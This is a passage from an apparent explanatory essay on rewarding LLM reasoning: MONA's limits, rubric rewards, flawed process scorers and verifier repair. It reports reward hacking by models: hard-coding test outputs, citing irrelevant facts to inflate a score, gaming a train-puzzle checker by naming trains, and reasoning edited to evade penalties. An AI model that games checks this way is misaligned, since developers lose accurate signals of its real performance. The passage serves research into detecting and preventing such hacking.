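Training on approval that is independent of outcomes limits a model's capability, because the model has no incentive to learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later understood that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. For the same reason, the model trained on approval in the example with three methods does not choose the unfamiliar proof,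 and its rate of valid solutions is 0.6 instead of 0.7.

MONA also does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they considered the risks limited. They recommended more monitoring first.

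### Rubric rewards and their errors

Developers can also reward sound reasoning with rubrics, usually by giving the whole solution one score. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the outcome reward with such a score when training Qwen3-4B-Base. A "miracle step" is a jump to the correct answer without a valid derivation. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, and a smaller model learned to apply them.

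They then gave the trained models 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME. After rubric training, the model produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution for 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% after outcome training. Miracle steps across their tests fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, an increase they attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

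The rubric-trained model also reached at least one correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning, on about 84% of problems, compared with 58% for the outcome-trained model. Outcome training had therefore not found the best policy for its own reward, so some of the rubric's benefit may come from better learning instead of a better optimum. Gemini-2.5-Pro also judged the final solutions, though human checks found no bias towards the rubric-trained model. Mang and colleagues warn that a fixed scorer may undervalue new but valid reasoning as the policy improves.

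*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program can compute the right score, to separate the effect of rewarding reasons from the effect of scoring them badly. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. The program found every minimal set of facts that settled the decision and compared these with the facts the model cited.

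| Training reward | Score according to that reward | True score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.731 |
| Exact score for the cited facts | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Correct decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Whether the cited facts suffice for the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |

The model already made the right decision almost every time, so the outcome reward gave it nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 updates. The exact process reward improved the explanations. The reward for citing sufficient facts made them worse, because the model learned to cite irrelevant facts as well. One explanation cited eight facts when three settled the decision. This reward also made explanations worse in further runs, though by varying amounts.

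The flawed process reward thus did more harm than the outcome reward it might have replaced. Arunkumar and colleagues could anticipate this by testing the scorers on pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew. The reward for sufficient facts scored the worse explanation higher in about 21% of pairs. The outcome reward did so in about 50%, no better than chance, but it did less damage because it rarely pushed the model in any direction. A developer therefore needs to know how often a scorer makes errors, which errors it makes, and whether the policy can learn to cause them.

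A more accurate judge does not help with qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions and used three stronger models to check the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But even with the strong judge, the trained model was preferred to the original only by evaluators that used the rubric. Evaluators without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

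Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can also change the writing without changing the behaviour.

### Repairing the outcome reward

A commenter on the Ought post suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can work. Its puzzles describe several trains and ask for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A checker that tests the rule only on the trains in the puzzle also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name.

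Helff and colleagues repaired the checker by renaming the trains and cars before testing the rule. A real rule still works after this change, but a list of names fails. They trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker used in training. The copy trained with the original checker increasingly gave answers that passed only under the original names, while the copy trained with the repaired checker did not. This is the kind of controlled training experiment that Ren and colleagues' conjecture lacks, although it covers only one type of puzzle.

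Renaming exposes these shortcuts because they depend on the names, unlike valid rules. It would not expose a formula guessed from small cases, which stays correct whatever the symbols are called. To catch such a guess, the checker would have to examine the derivation itself, as a proof checker can once someone has stated the problem formally. In the example with three methods, a checker that accepted only valid solutions would give expected rewards of 0.6 for the standard derivation, 0 for the guess and 0.7 for the unfamiliar proof. The unfamiliar proof would then be optimal, and potential-based shaping would keep it optimal even if the overseer scored it poorly.
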